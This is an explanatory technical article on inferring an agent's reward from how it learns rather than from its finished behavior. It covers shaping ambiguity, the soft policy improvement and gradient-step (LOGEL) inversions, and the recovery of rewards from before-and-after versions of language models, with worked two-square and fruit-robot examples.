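# Inferring rewards from how an agent learns rather than from how it finally behaves

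## Inferring a goal from an agent that is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Most IRL methods assume the agent has already mastered its task. A smaller family of methods starts while the agent is still improving and treats its mistakes and changes of course as evidence too. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduced this version of the problem in *Learning from a Learner* with a story about a board game. Alice learns a traditional game by playing against her grandfather, who is no expert, and needs a few rounds before she can beat him. Bob, who doesn't know the game and shares no language with either of them, watches. They ask whether Bob can work out the game from Alice's improving play and then play it better than both Alice and her grandfather.

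Alice is the *learner* and Bob is the *observer*. Bob wants to infer the *reward*, the function that scores each move in each situation. Alice is trying to accumulate these scores.

### A world of two squares

A small example world has a square of dry floor, with a square of mud to its left and a door to its right. The learner starts on the floor. The two squares are the *states*, and in each the learner has two *actions*, left and right. On the floor, right leads out of the door and left leads into the mud. In the mud, right leads back to the floor and left leaves the learner where it is. An *episode* is one sequence of states and actions that ends at the door. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. Here they are all zero or one, but on a slippery floor a step to the right might succeed only eight times in ten.

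The reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is 1 for going out of the door, 0 for stepping from the floor into the mud, and −1 for any move made in the mud. Later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is 0.9 here. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its discounted rewards. Walking straight out has a return of 1, and the detour left, right, right has a return of 0 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09.

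A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its *expected return* is the average return of the episodes it produces. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. In the two squares, the optimal policy is to go right everywhere.

Real agents rarely act so cleanly, and many models therefore use a *Boltzmann policy*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still occur:

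$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the temperature. A Boltzmann learner on the floor that uses the optimal policy's action values goes right about 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2.

### What finished behavior leaves open

Ordinary IRL assumes that an expert's behavior is optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward that would make it so. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem back to 1964, when the control theorist Kalman asked whether one could infer the costs an optimal controller minimizes from its behavior.

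Too many rewards pass the test, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it fits any expert perfectly and is of no use to Bob.

*Shaping* produces a less obvious set of impostors. Pick any function $g$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for the end of the episode, and replace the reward by

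$$\bar r(s,a) = r(s,a) + g(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the transition probabilities. Along an episode the added terms cancel. Each step subtracts $\gamma g(s')$, and the next step, which starts in $s'$ and counts $\gamma$ times as much, adds the same amount back. Only $g$ of the starting state survives, and the learner cannot change that by acting differently. Every action value in a state therefore rises by the same $g(s)$, and the ranking of the actions stays as it was. The result goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, who also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

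Now let $g$ be 2 in the mud and 0 on the floor.

| Square and move | Original reward | Original Q | Shaped reward | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, right (out of the door) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor, left (into the mud) | 0 | −0.09 | −1.8 | −0.09 |
| Mud, right (back to the floor) | −1 | −0.10 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Mud, left (stay in the mud) | −1 | −1.09 | −0.8 | 0.91 |

The reward for moving right in the mud has changed from −1 to 1, but moving right is still the best action in both squares, by the same margins as before (1.09 on the floor and 0.99 in the mud).

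Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. An observer who only wants to act well in these same two squares can use either reward. But suppose someone builds a wall between the mud and the floor, so that a learner who enters the mud can never get out. Under the shaped reward, pushing right against the wall yields 1 per attempt forever, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that optimizes the shaped reward would now walk into the mud and stay there, which is the worst thing it could do under the original reward. Cao and colleagues also stress that predicting an agent's behavior in a changed environment requires the specific reward, not just one that reproduces the old behavior.

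Noise in the expert's behavior helps an observer rule out some rewards. A zero reward, for example, would make a Boltzmann policy pick left and right equally often, so an observer who sees 75% right can reject it. The observer still can't detect shaping, because shaping doesn't change the margins between actions. According to the results of Skalse and colleagues, shaping is the only ambiguity left if the observer sees the whole policy and knows the temperature, and if the reward depends only on state and action. Cao and colleagues reach the same answer for a closely related policy by counting. With two squares and two actions in each, the reward has four numbers. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, one per square, because the probabilities within a square must sum to one. That leaves two numbers free, which are the two values of $g$.

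*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, but there the reward is also undetermined wherever the expert's policy never goes. This gap is wide for a good expert. In the two squares, for example, an expert walks out of the door and never enters the mud. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states is then almost unconstrained, as long as the penalty for getting there offsets it. A step to the right in the mud could give a reward of 50, provided that stepping into the mud carried a penalty of 45.

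One way to narrow down an agent's reward is to watch the same agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that observing it under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. An agent that is still learning instead provides many policies in one environment, all aimed at the same reward.

### What a learner adds and what it hides

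In Jacq and colleagues' setup, the observer sees a sequence of states and actions, and assumes that a reward function motivates the learner and that the learner gets better by that reward while the observer watches. One policy is better than another if its expected return is higher. The observer then has to find the reward that best explains the learner's whole *learning trajectory*, the sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ it passes through. An observer who recovers the right reward, rather than copying the learner, can keep optimizing it after the learner has stopped and end up performing better than the learner.

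To infer a reward from a change of policy, the observer needs a *learning rule*, the procedure that turns the learner's present policy and experience into its next policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) write this rule as a function, $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \omega)$, where the numbers $\theta$ determine the policy and the numbers $\omega$ determine the reward. The observer sees or estimates $\theta$, assumes an $f$, and solves for $\omega$. Ramponi and colleagues assume that $f$ is a step along the gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest.

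Jacq and colleagues use *soft policy improvement* instead. The learner computes the action values of its current policy, and its next policy is the Boltzmann policy for those values. Suppose the learner in the two squares starts by choosing left and right equally often. Left from the floor is then worth −2.01, because the learner will linger in the mud, and right is worth 1. After one improvement at temperature 1, the learner chooses right 95% of the time on the floor and 83% of the time in the mud. (These figures leave out a bonus for randomness that Jacq and colleagues add to the values.) They prove that under this rule, two consecutive policies determine the reward up to shaping.

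Watching a learner is useful largely because learners make bad moves. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an experienced driver would never enter. The learner's reactions there help to show which states are good and which to avoid. In the two-square example, a hundred episodes contain, on average, 200 choices made in the mud under the learner's first policy, about six under its second, and none under a perfect expert's.

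The same bad moves can also mislead an observer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film service whose user tries a range of genres before deciding that they like thrillers most. The early choices reflect the user's ignorance, so a service that treats them as evidence of taste will recommend the wrong films. Similarly, an observer who ran ordinary IRL on the first hundred episodes in the two squares would see left and right equally often and conclude that the learner has no preference, when the learner has not yet discovered the mud's penalty. Learners also may not improve steadily. Ramponi and colleagues object that people make mistakes as they learn, and that their performance can drop before it rises again.

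Watching an agent learn also doesn't reveal shaping by itself. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner who receives a shaped reward makes the same updates throughout learning as one who receives the original reward but starts from different action values. For example, a learner who gets the shaped reward from the table and starts with all its estimates at zero behaves just like one who gets the original reward and starts with an estimate of −2 for every action in the mud. For many kinds of policy, an observer can't tell the two apart, however long they watch, unless they know the learner's initial estimates.

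Some observers will not know the learning rule, only that the learner does well in the long run. This can be defined precisely using *regret*, the reward a learner has lost compared with the best fixed policy. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time. Each detour through the mud lowers the return by 1.09 compared with walking straight out, so ten detours in a thousand episodes give a regret of 10.9, or about 0.01 per episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer who knows only that the learner is no-regret can in general infer no more than which action it prefers in each state. They also warn against using a Boltzmann policy as a model of learning, because its errors can continue forever at the same rate. They therefore add a separate assumption that the learner's estimates of its action values get closer to the truth over time.

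### Three grades of access

Most of the cleanest theoretical results assume that the observer knows the learner's *exact successive policies*, meaning the probability of every move the learner might have made before and after each lesson. In the theorem of Jacq and colleagues, the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. Nobody has this access to a person, but an experimenter who builds an artificial learner does.

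When the observer receives *batches of episodes*, it sees samples from each policy and knows where one policy ends and the next begins. It estimates each policy by *behavioral cloning*, fitting the actions seen in each state, and then works from the estimates. Jacq and colleagues gave the observer 1,000 state-action pairs per policy in one test. For harder tasks, they trained the learner with proximal policy optimization, partly because this standard algorithm keeps the policy fixed while it gathers experience, which makes the sequence of policies easier to infer.

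A *continuous stream of actions* has no such marks, and the learner may change after every step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this setting, where all the learning takes place within a single episode. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, study a milder case, where the policy shifts while the observer collects episodes and the observer can't tell which episode came from which policy. They group the episodes into bundles of $B$ in a row and clone one policy per bundle. A larger $B$ reduces the part of their error bound due to scarce data, which is proportional to $1/(BT)$, where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. But it increases the part due to mixing different policies, which grows with $(B-1)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ caps how far the policy moves from one episode to the next. The method therefore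 needs a slow learner and is poorly suited to a person who grasps a game in three rounds, as Alice nearly does.

Theory can show which rewards could be identified from unlimited data if the agent followed a given learning rule. Simulations can show whether an algorithm recovers a reward the experimenter chose. Laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter controls the payoffs, can show which learning rules fit real animals and people. In field data, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can at most test whether an inferred reward predicts what the learner does next.

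## Theory: what one policy improvement reveals about the reward

The main theorem of Jacq and colleagues shows how to compute a reward from two consecutive policies of a learner. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and it shows that little of that reward comes from the change between the policies.

### From two policies to a reward

A learner that always switched to its single best action would stop exploring. The theorem therefore assumes that the learner also collects a bonus at every step, equal to the temperature $\alpha$ times the *entropy* of its policy. Entropy measures randomness: it is zero for a certain choice and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for a fair coin flip. With the bonus included, the action values of the first policy $\pi_1$ obey the *soft Bellman equation*:

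$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')\big(Q(s',a') - \alpha\ln\pi_1(a'|s')\big)\Big]$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The term $-\alpha\ln\pi_1$, averaged over the actions, is the bonus.

Soft policy improvement then sets $\pi_2(a|s) = \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)/Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities in state $s$ sum to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives

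$$\alpha\ln\pi_2(a|s) = Q(s,a) - \alpha\ln Z(s)$$

The observer knows the left side. On the right, the unknown $Z(s)$ depends on the state but not on the action. Write $g(s)$ for $-\alpha\ln Z(s)$. Shaping with $g$ raises the soft action values by $g(s)$, just as it does the ordinary ones. So $\alpha\ln\pi_2$ is the action value that $\pi_1$ would have under a shaped version $\bar r$ of the true reward, and it must satisfy the same Bellman equation with $\bar r$ in place of $r$:

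$$\alpha\ln\pi_2(a|s) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')\big(\alpha\ln\pi_2(a'|s') - \alpha\ln\pi_1(a'|s')\big)\Big]$$

The inner sum is $-\alpha$ times the *KL divergence* of the two policies. This quantity, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum p\ln(p/q)$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. Moving it to the other side gives the theorem:

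$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha\ln\pi_2(a|s) + \alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big]$$

Since $\bar r$ differs from $r$ only by shaping, both have the same optimal policy. (The printed proof omits the division by $\alpha$ in the exponent, but the result stands once it is put back.)

Take the two squares again, with a temperature of 0.5 and a learner that starts by going left and right equally often. Its first improvement, bonus included, takes it to 97% right on the floor and 91% right in the mud. The theorem then gives:

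| Square and move | True reward | New probability | $\alpha\ln\pi_2$ | KL term | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, right (out of the door) | 1 | 0.968 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Floor, left (into the mud) | 0 | 0.032 | −1.72 | 0.25 | −1.47 |
| Mud, right (back to the floor) | −1 | 0.909 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mud, left (stay in the mud) | −1 | 0.091 | −1.20 | 0.25 | −0.95 |

The recovered rewards are very different from the originals. Leaving through the door now has a slightly negative reward, and moving from the mud back to the floor has the highest. But right is still the best action in both squares, by the same margins as under the true reward, 1.09 and 0.99.

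To fill in such a table, the observer needs the new policy in the state itself and both policies in every state that could come next. The temperature $\alpha$ multiplies the whole formula, so an observer who doesn't know it can still recover the reward up to a positive factor. The observer also needs the discount factor $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities. These enter only the KL term, and errors in them distort some rewards more than others. The largest assumption is that the learner actually follows the rule.

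### When the reward depends on the state alone

Sometimes the observer knows that the reward depends on where the learner is and not on what it does there. Shaping usually breaks this pattern, so most of the shaped impostors drop out. Jacq and colleagues look for a reward $\bar r(s)$ and a function $f(s)$ that together reproduce the recovered numbers:

$$\bar r_{1\to2}(s,a) = \bar r(s) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')]$$

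In a small world they can do this by least squares. The mud shows why this works. Its true reward is −1 for either move, but the recovered rewards are 0.42 and −0.95. An observer who knew that the two moves earn the same reward could attribute the whole gap of 1.37 to shaping. Since the moves differ only in where they lead, the gap must be 0.9 times the difference in $f$ between the two squares they lead to, which removes one of the two free numbers.

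For deterministic worlds, Jacq and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Learning robust rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018), according to which a state-only reward is then determined up to a constant. Cao and colleagues found that the theorem's condition on the actions is imprecise and, on some readings, too weak. In their sharper condition, two states are linked if, from some third state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. If the transitions are deterministic, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when chains of such links join all the states.

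A chessboard on which every move changes the color of the square fails this test, because links only join squares of the same color. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that we add 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1 from the reward of every black one. The 0.9 added on a white square then cancels the discounted loss on the black square that follows, whatever the learner does. Letting the learner stand still would fix the problem, because a white square would then be linked to its black neighbors.

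### What the earlier policy contributes

The first policy appears only in the KL term. If $\gamma = 0$, that term vanishes and the reward is $\alpha\ln\pi_2$. This is the case for a gambler choosing among slot machines when today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's machines. A learner with $\gamma = 0$ reaches its final policy in one improvement, whatever its first policy was.

When future rewards count, the first policy does matter. At its first improvement, the learner in the two squares valued the mud as if it would keep following its indecisive first policy there, which made the mud look worse than it is for a competent agent. The learner therefore overshoots. It goes right on the floor 97% of the time after one improvement, but under this rule it eventually settles at 87%. An observer who mistook the second policy for the final one would use $\alpha\ln\pi_2$ alone and conclude that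 a detour through the mud loses 1.76 in reward. The true loss is 1.09, and the KL term accounts for the difference.

So the observer needs the earlier policy to correct for the learner's inexperience. It doesn't follow that the observer ends up knowing more than it would from watching an expert. Setting $\pi_1 = \pi_2$ in the theorem describes a learner that has finished, a *soft-optimal expert*, and the formula again gives a reward that is correct up to shaping. This is the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found by counting, and they also give it in full. For any function $v$ of the state there is exactly one reward,

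$$r(s,a) = \alpha\ln\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

under which $\pi$ is soft-optimal and $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The same family of rewards is left over whether the observer watches an exact step of learning or the exact final result.

Watching longer doesn't help either. Jacq and colleagues prove that a reward and its shaped version lead to the same improvement from every starting policy, so a learner goes through the same sequence of policies under both. Even an experimenter who could reset the learner to any policy and let it improve again would learn nothing new. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities would help, as Cao and colleagues showed for experts, but that requires changing the problem the learner faces, which goes beyond watching it learn.

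A third policy is still useful for checking the assumptions. Three policies yield two recovered rewards, and if the learner follows the assumed rule, these can differ only by shaping. In the two-square example, shaping has two free numbers with which to match four differences between the rewards, so a wrong discount factor or learning rule can cause a mismatch.

### Where a learner can still help

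When the policies are known exactly, then, a learner reveals no more about the reward than a soft-optimal expert does. Any advantage of observing a learner must arise because real data don't give the policies exactly.

One of these is coverage. Knowing a policy exactly includes knowing what the agent would do in places it hardly ever goes. A learner's bad moves take it to such places, but the theorem limits how much this helps. In the two squares, the learner makes about 200 choices in the mud in 100 episodes under its first policy, but it makes them at random, so they carry no information about the reward. (They do show where the moves lead, which helps if the transition probabilities are unknown.) The second policy's choices are informative, but it makes only about four in the mud in 100 episodes. The finished soft-optimal expert, at 87% right, would make about 17. So a learner offers better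 coverage than an expert who makes almost no mistakes, but not necessarily better than a noisy expert. A learner that improves in many small steps is also more useful than one that improves in large ones.

Sampling error is the other problem, and the logarithm makes it worse. The second policy goes left in the mud 9% of the time. If we observe only four choices there, the chance that all four are to the right is about two in three. The estimated probability of going left is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and so is the recovered reward. Jacq and colleagues guard against this by penalizing estimated policies that are too close to deterministic. They also fit one common reward to all the observed improvements, with a separate shaping function for each. A long learning trajectory helps because every step is another noisy measurement of the same reward.

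More data from an expert would also reduce the noise. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error of a reward reconstructed from a limited sample of a soft-optimal expert's behavior. The bounds apply to one reward, chosen by least squares from all those that fit the behavior.

The learner's advantage over an expert is clearest when the expert acts deterministically. An expert who always goes right shows that right is at least as good as left, but not how much better. Cao and colleagues note that any positive reward for the chosen action and zero for the others would explain such behavior. A soft learner also reveals the margins, meaning how much better one action is than another. But in the theorem these margins come from the randomness in the learner's choices, and an expert with the same randomness would reveal them too. Comparing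 a noisy learner with a deterministic expert therefore changes both whether the agent is learning and how random its choices are.

### A rule under which the change itself is the evidence

Soft policy improvement throws the old policy away and builds a new one from the action values. A learner might instead adjust the policy it has:

$$\pi_2(a|s) \propto \pi_1(a|s)\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

An agent arrives at this *proportional update* if it maximizes its expected action value minus a penalty for straying from its current policy, namely $\lambda$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)$. A large $\lambda$ makes for small steps. Taking logarithms now gives

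$$Q(s,a) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)} + \lambda\ln Z(s)$$

The action values are the logarithm of the *ratio* of the two policies, plus an unknown term for each state. If these are ordinary action values, with no bonus for randomness, the remaining steps go through as before and lead to

$$\bar r(s,a) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)} + \lambda\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big]$$

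Apart from the name of the constant, this theorem differs from the earlier one only in replacing $\ln\pi_2$ with $\ln(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. The observer now infers the reward from how much more likely an action has become, rather than from how likely it is. Suppose $\gamma = 0$ and a learner's odds of going right rise from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 16:1. Each step multiplies the odds by four, which implies that right is better than left by $\lambda\ln 4$, or about $1.39\lambda$.

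The earlier policy is now needed even when $\gamma = 0$, because the second policy alone could result from a large update to a uniform policy or a small update to one that already favored the action. Shaping remains undetectable because each state still has an unknown term.

Suppose a learner goes right 75% of the time both before and after an update. The soft rule implies a definite preference for right, while the proportional rule implies no preference. An observer who assumes the wrong rule can therefore be wrong about whether the learner prefers right at all.

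### Before and after: two versions of a language model

The proportional rule has an important application in language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train a model to give answers that people prefer. In the usual procedure they fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers, then train the language model to maximize that reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference version, typically the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and so

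$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

This is the proportional inversion with the prompt as the state, the whole answer as the action and no later steps. The two policies are those at the start and end of a training run, rather than at neighboring steps within it. The unknown term depends only on the prompt, so the formula can only compare answers to the same prompt. If training raises one answer's probability from 1% to 4% and lowers another's from 2% to 1%, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the first answer's reward is 0.21 higher than the second's.

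Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to train models. Human comparisons depend only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and a developer can fit the language model to the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the identity in reverse to investigate what a model's training rewarded.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *IR³*, because they knew the true rewards. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with five known reward models, then tried to reconstruct each reward from answers sampled before and after training. Their method teaches a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among several of the original model's. The scores that do this best equal the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the method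 doesn't need to compute the ratio directly. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical ordering. They then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred these models' answers to those of the models trained on the true rewards in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would be parity. Beigi and colleagues claim only to explain the shift in behavior, not to recover the exact reward. Still, the results are good evidence that two versions of a model contain most of the information about the reward that separates them, at least when the trainers used exactly the penalized objective that the method assumes.

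That last condition matters because the formula gives an answer for any pair of models, whether or not a reward led from one to the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) deliberately uses this to describe how the values of two models differ. It computes the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, into Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model, although no such training took place. The paper also reports that the raw log ratio is unusable in practice because of the long tail of very unlikely tokens, the same weakness that appeared in the mud example, and it weights the ratio to compensate.

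Most of this work compares only two versions of a model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) comes closer to using a learning trajectory. It shows that, under standard assumptions, training a model to copy example answers is equivalent to a form of IRL. To get a reward for each token, it takes the token's log probability under the trained model and subtracts its log probability under an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through the same training run. The checkpoint is chosen to give a useful signal for further training, not to reconstruct what happened between the two.

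Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, extend the inversion to models that act in the world by calling software tools or talking to users. The replies they get are partly random. For plain text, where each token simply extends what came before, earlier work had read the log ratio as the reward for that token. Oh and colleagues show that with random replies

$$r(s,a) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} + V(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

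where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ under the optimal policy. They conclude that the exact reward is out of reach, and that the log ratio gives the *advantage* instead, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The extra terms are shaping once more, with $V$ as the function and no discounting. In a deterministic world they cancel along every episode except for the value of the starting state. With random replies they cancel only on average, and a single episode keeps a remainder that reflects good or bad luck.

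Their experiments use this score to choose the best of several attempts, to predict failure and to find the step at which a group of agents went wrong. The score did better than trained reward models on these tasks, which shows that the ratio is useful but not that it matches the reward the developers used. They also argue that the result covers training methods that clip each update instead of applying an explicit penalty, since clipping limits how far the policy can move. But this limit alone doesn't give the policy the exponential form that the inversion requires.

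Oh and colleagues warn that if the reference is too far from the trained model, general differences between the two obscure the effect of the reward, and if it is too close, there is too little signal to separate good actions from bad. With a series of closely spaced checkpoints, an observer could choose a suitable reference and also run the consistency check that requires a third policy. Most developers don't release such checkpoints, so Oh and colleagues had to use the pairs that were public.

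## Theory: rewards recovered from gradient steps

Soft policy improvement replaces the whole policy at once. Many artificial learners instead adjust the parameters of their policy, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, by a small step along the gradient. Ramponi and colleagues designed LOGEL ("Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner") for such learners. It reduces the search for a reward to a set of linear equations.

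### Solving for the weights

The observer first chooses *features* $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_q$, quantities that might matter to the learner, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s,a) = \omega\cdot\phi(s,a)$, so only the weights $\omega$ are unknown. The expected return is also a weighted sum, $\omega\cdot\psi(\theta)$, where $\psi(\theta)$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy with parameters $\theta$.

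The *Jacobian* $\nabla\psi$ is a table of slopes, with a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which that feature's total changes as that parameter rises. A learner that climbs the gradient changes its parameters by

$$\Delta_t = \alpha_t\,\nabla\psi_t\,\omega$$

where $\alpha_t$ is now the size of the step, not a temperature. If the observer knows everything here except $\omega$, least squares over $m$ steps gives

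$$\hat\omega = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^m \alpha_t^2\,\nabla\psi_t^\top\nabla\psi_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_{t=1}^m \alpha_t\,\nabla\psi_t^\top\Delta_t$$

Suppose a robot gathers apples and pears, a single number $\theta$ sets its policy, and the features count the two kinds of fruit. At the first step, raising $\theta$ brings in 1 more apple and 2 more pears per unit, so the Jacobian is (1, 2). The step size is 0.1 and the robot raises $\theta$ by 0.8, so $\omega_1 + 2\omega_2 = 8$. At a later step the Jacobian is (2, 1) and the robot raises $\theta$ by 0.7, so $2\omega_1 + \omega_2 = 7$. The only solution is $\omega = (2, 3)$, which means an apple is worth 2 and a pear 3.

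With the first step alone, a whole line of weight vectors would solve the equations, and the matrix in the formula would have no inverse. In such cases, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights. With a very light penalty, the first step gives (1.6, 3.2). This is the shortest vector on the line, but nothing in the robot's behavior favors it over the others. When there are more equations than weights, a poor fit indicates that the assumed learning rule is wrong.

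The observer can estimate the Jacobian from the learner's own episodes with standard policy-gradient formulas, which credit each action with the features that follow it. Unlike the theorem of Jacq and colleagues, these formulas don't require the transition probabilities. The steps also don't all have to be improvements, because the equation for $\Delta_t$ still holds when a gradient learner takes too large a step and loses return.

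### Unknown step sizes and unknown parameters

An observer rarely knows the step size. If it is constant, doubling $\alpha$ and halving $\omega$ gives the same steps, so the observer can recover only the ratio of the components of $\omega$, 2:3. This matters little, because rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The weights are harder to recover if the learner may change its step size at every update. LOGEL then alternates between two steps: finding the best positive step size for each update with the weights fixed, and solving for the weights with the step sizes fixed. For the robot, any weights that make both $\omega_1 + 2\omega_2$ and $2\omega_1 + \omega_2$ positive fit perfectly. The weights (3, −1), for example, give sums of 1 and 5, and step sizes of 0.8 and 0.14 reproduce both of the robot's updates. The observer learns only the signs of the two sums, so it can't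 tell whether the robot likes pears. The alternation still converges, but the answer depends on where it starts.

The robot is an extreme case because it has only one parameter, so a step can only go up or down. Suppose it had two parameters that moved by 0.8 and 0.7 in the same step, and the rows of the Jacobian were (1, 2) and (2, 1). The unknown step size would cancel from the ratio of the two movements, so we could recover the 2:3 ratio of the reward weights. In general, a step in $d$ parameters gives $d - 1$ numbers that don't depend on its size.

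The observer must also describe the policy with the parameters the learner adjusts, because the direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures them. If the observer measures the robot's second parameter in units half as large, that parameter's movement becomes 1.4, its row of the Jacobian becomes (1, 0.5), and with a step size of 0.1 the equations give $\omega = (16, -4)$. The observer now concludes that the robot avoids pears, even though both descriptions cover the same policies. An observer who built the learner can look up its parameters, but for a person or an animal, the choice of parameters is a substantive assumption about how it learns.

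### What gradient steps cannot show

Gradient steps can't reveal shaping either. It adds the same constant to every policy's expected return, and a constant has zero gradient.

LOGEL can still return a single reward, because the observer has limited the candidates by choosing features. In the two squares of floor and mud, an observer who allows any reward needs four features, one for each combination of square and move. The learner can only leave a square as often as it arrives there, allowing for discounting, so two combinations of the feature totals are the same under every policy. These correspond to the two free values of $g$. The matrix in the closed form then has no inverse, however many steps the observer sees. A feature that is always 1 also leaves the matrix without an inverse if all episodes have the same length.

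The other limit is that the steps shrink as the learner approaches an optimum. Suppose a learner chooses once between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and let $\theta$ be its log-odds of choosing the better one. If it chooses that action with probability $p$, the gradient of its expected reward is $p(1-p)$. With a step size of 1, its log-odds move by 0.25 when it chooses at random, but by only 0.0099 once it is right 99% of the time. If an observer estimates $\theta$ from 1,000 choices before each step and 1,000 after, the standard error of the difference is 0.09 for the early step and 0.45 for the late one. The early step is almost three times as large as the noise, and the late one is about a forty-fifth of it.

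Rewards also become harder to recover as a learner settles on a choice when the learner doesn't use gradients. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study a learner that picks slot machines at random, favoring those it currently believes to be better. They work backward from the choice probabilities to the learner's believed differences in payoff. As the learner settles on one machine, many different beliefs lead to almost the same behavior, so tiny errors in the probabilities become large errors in the inferred beliefs. They therefore count only rounds in which the learner tries a machine other than its usual favorite and both machines have at least a minimum probability of being chosen, and there are few such rounds when it learns quickly.

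### Experts and the zero gradient

An expert takes no gradient steps, which is also informative because an optimal policy has zero gradient under the expert's own reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, Pirotta and Restelli (2016) therefore look for the reward weights $\omega$ that make the gradient $\nabla\psi\,\omega$ as small as possible. This avoids computing an optimal policy for each candidate reward.

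Suppose the fruit robot finishes learning at a policy where raising $\theta$ would gain 3 apples and lose 2 pears per unit. It must value the gain and the loss equally, so $3\omega_1 = 2\omega_2$ and the ratio is again 2:3. One finished policy therefore gives as much information about the ratio as two learning steps with an unknown constant step size.

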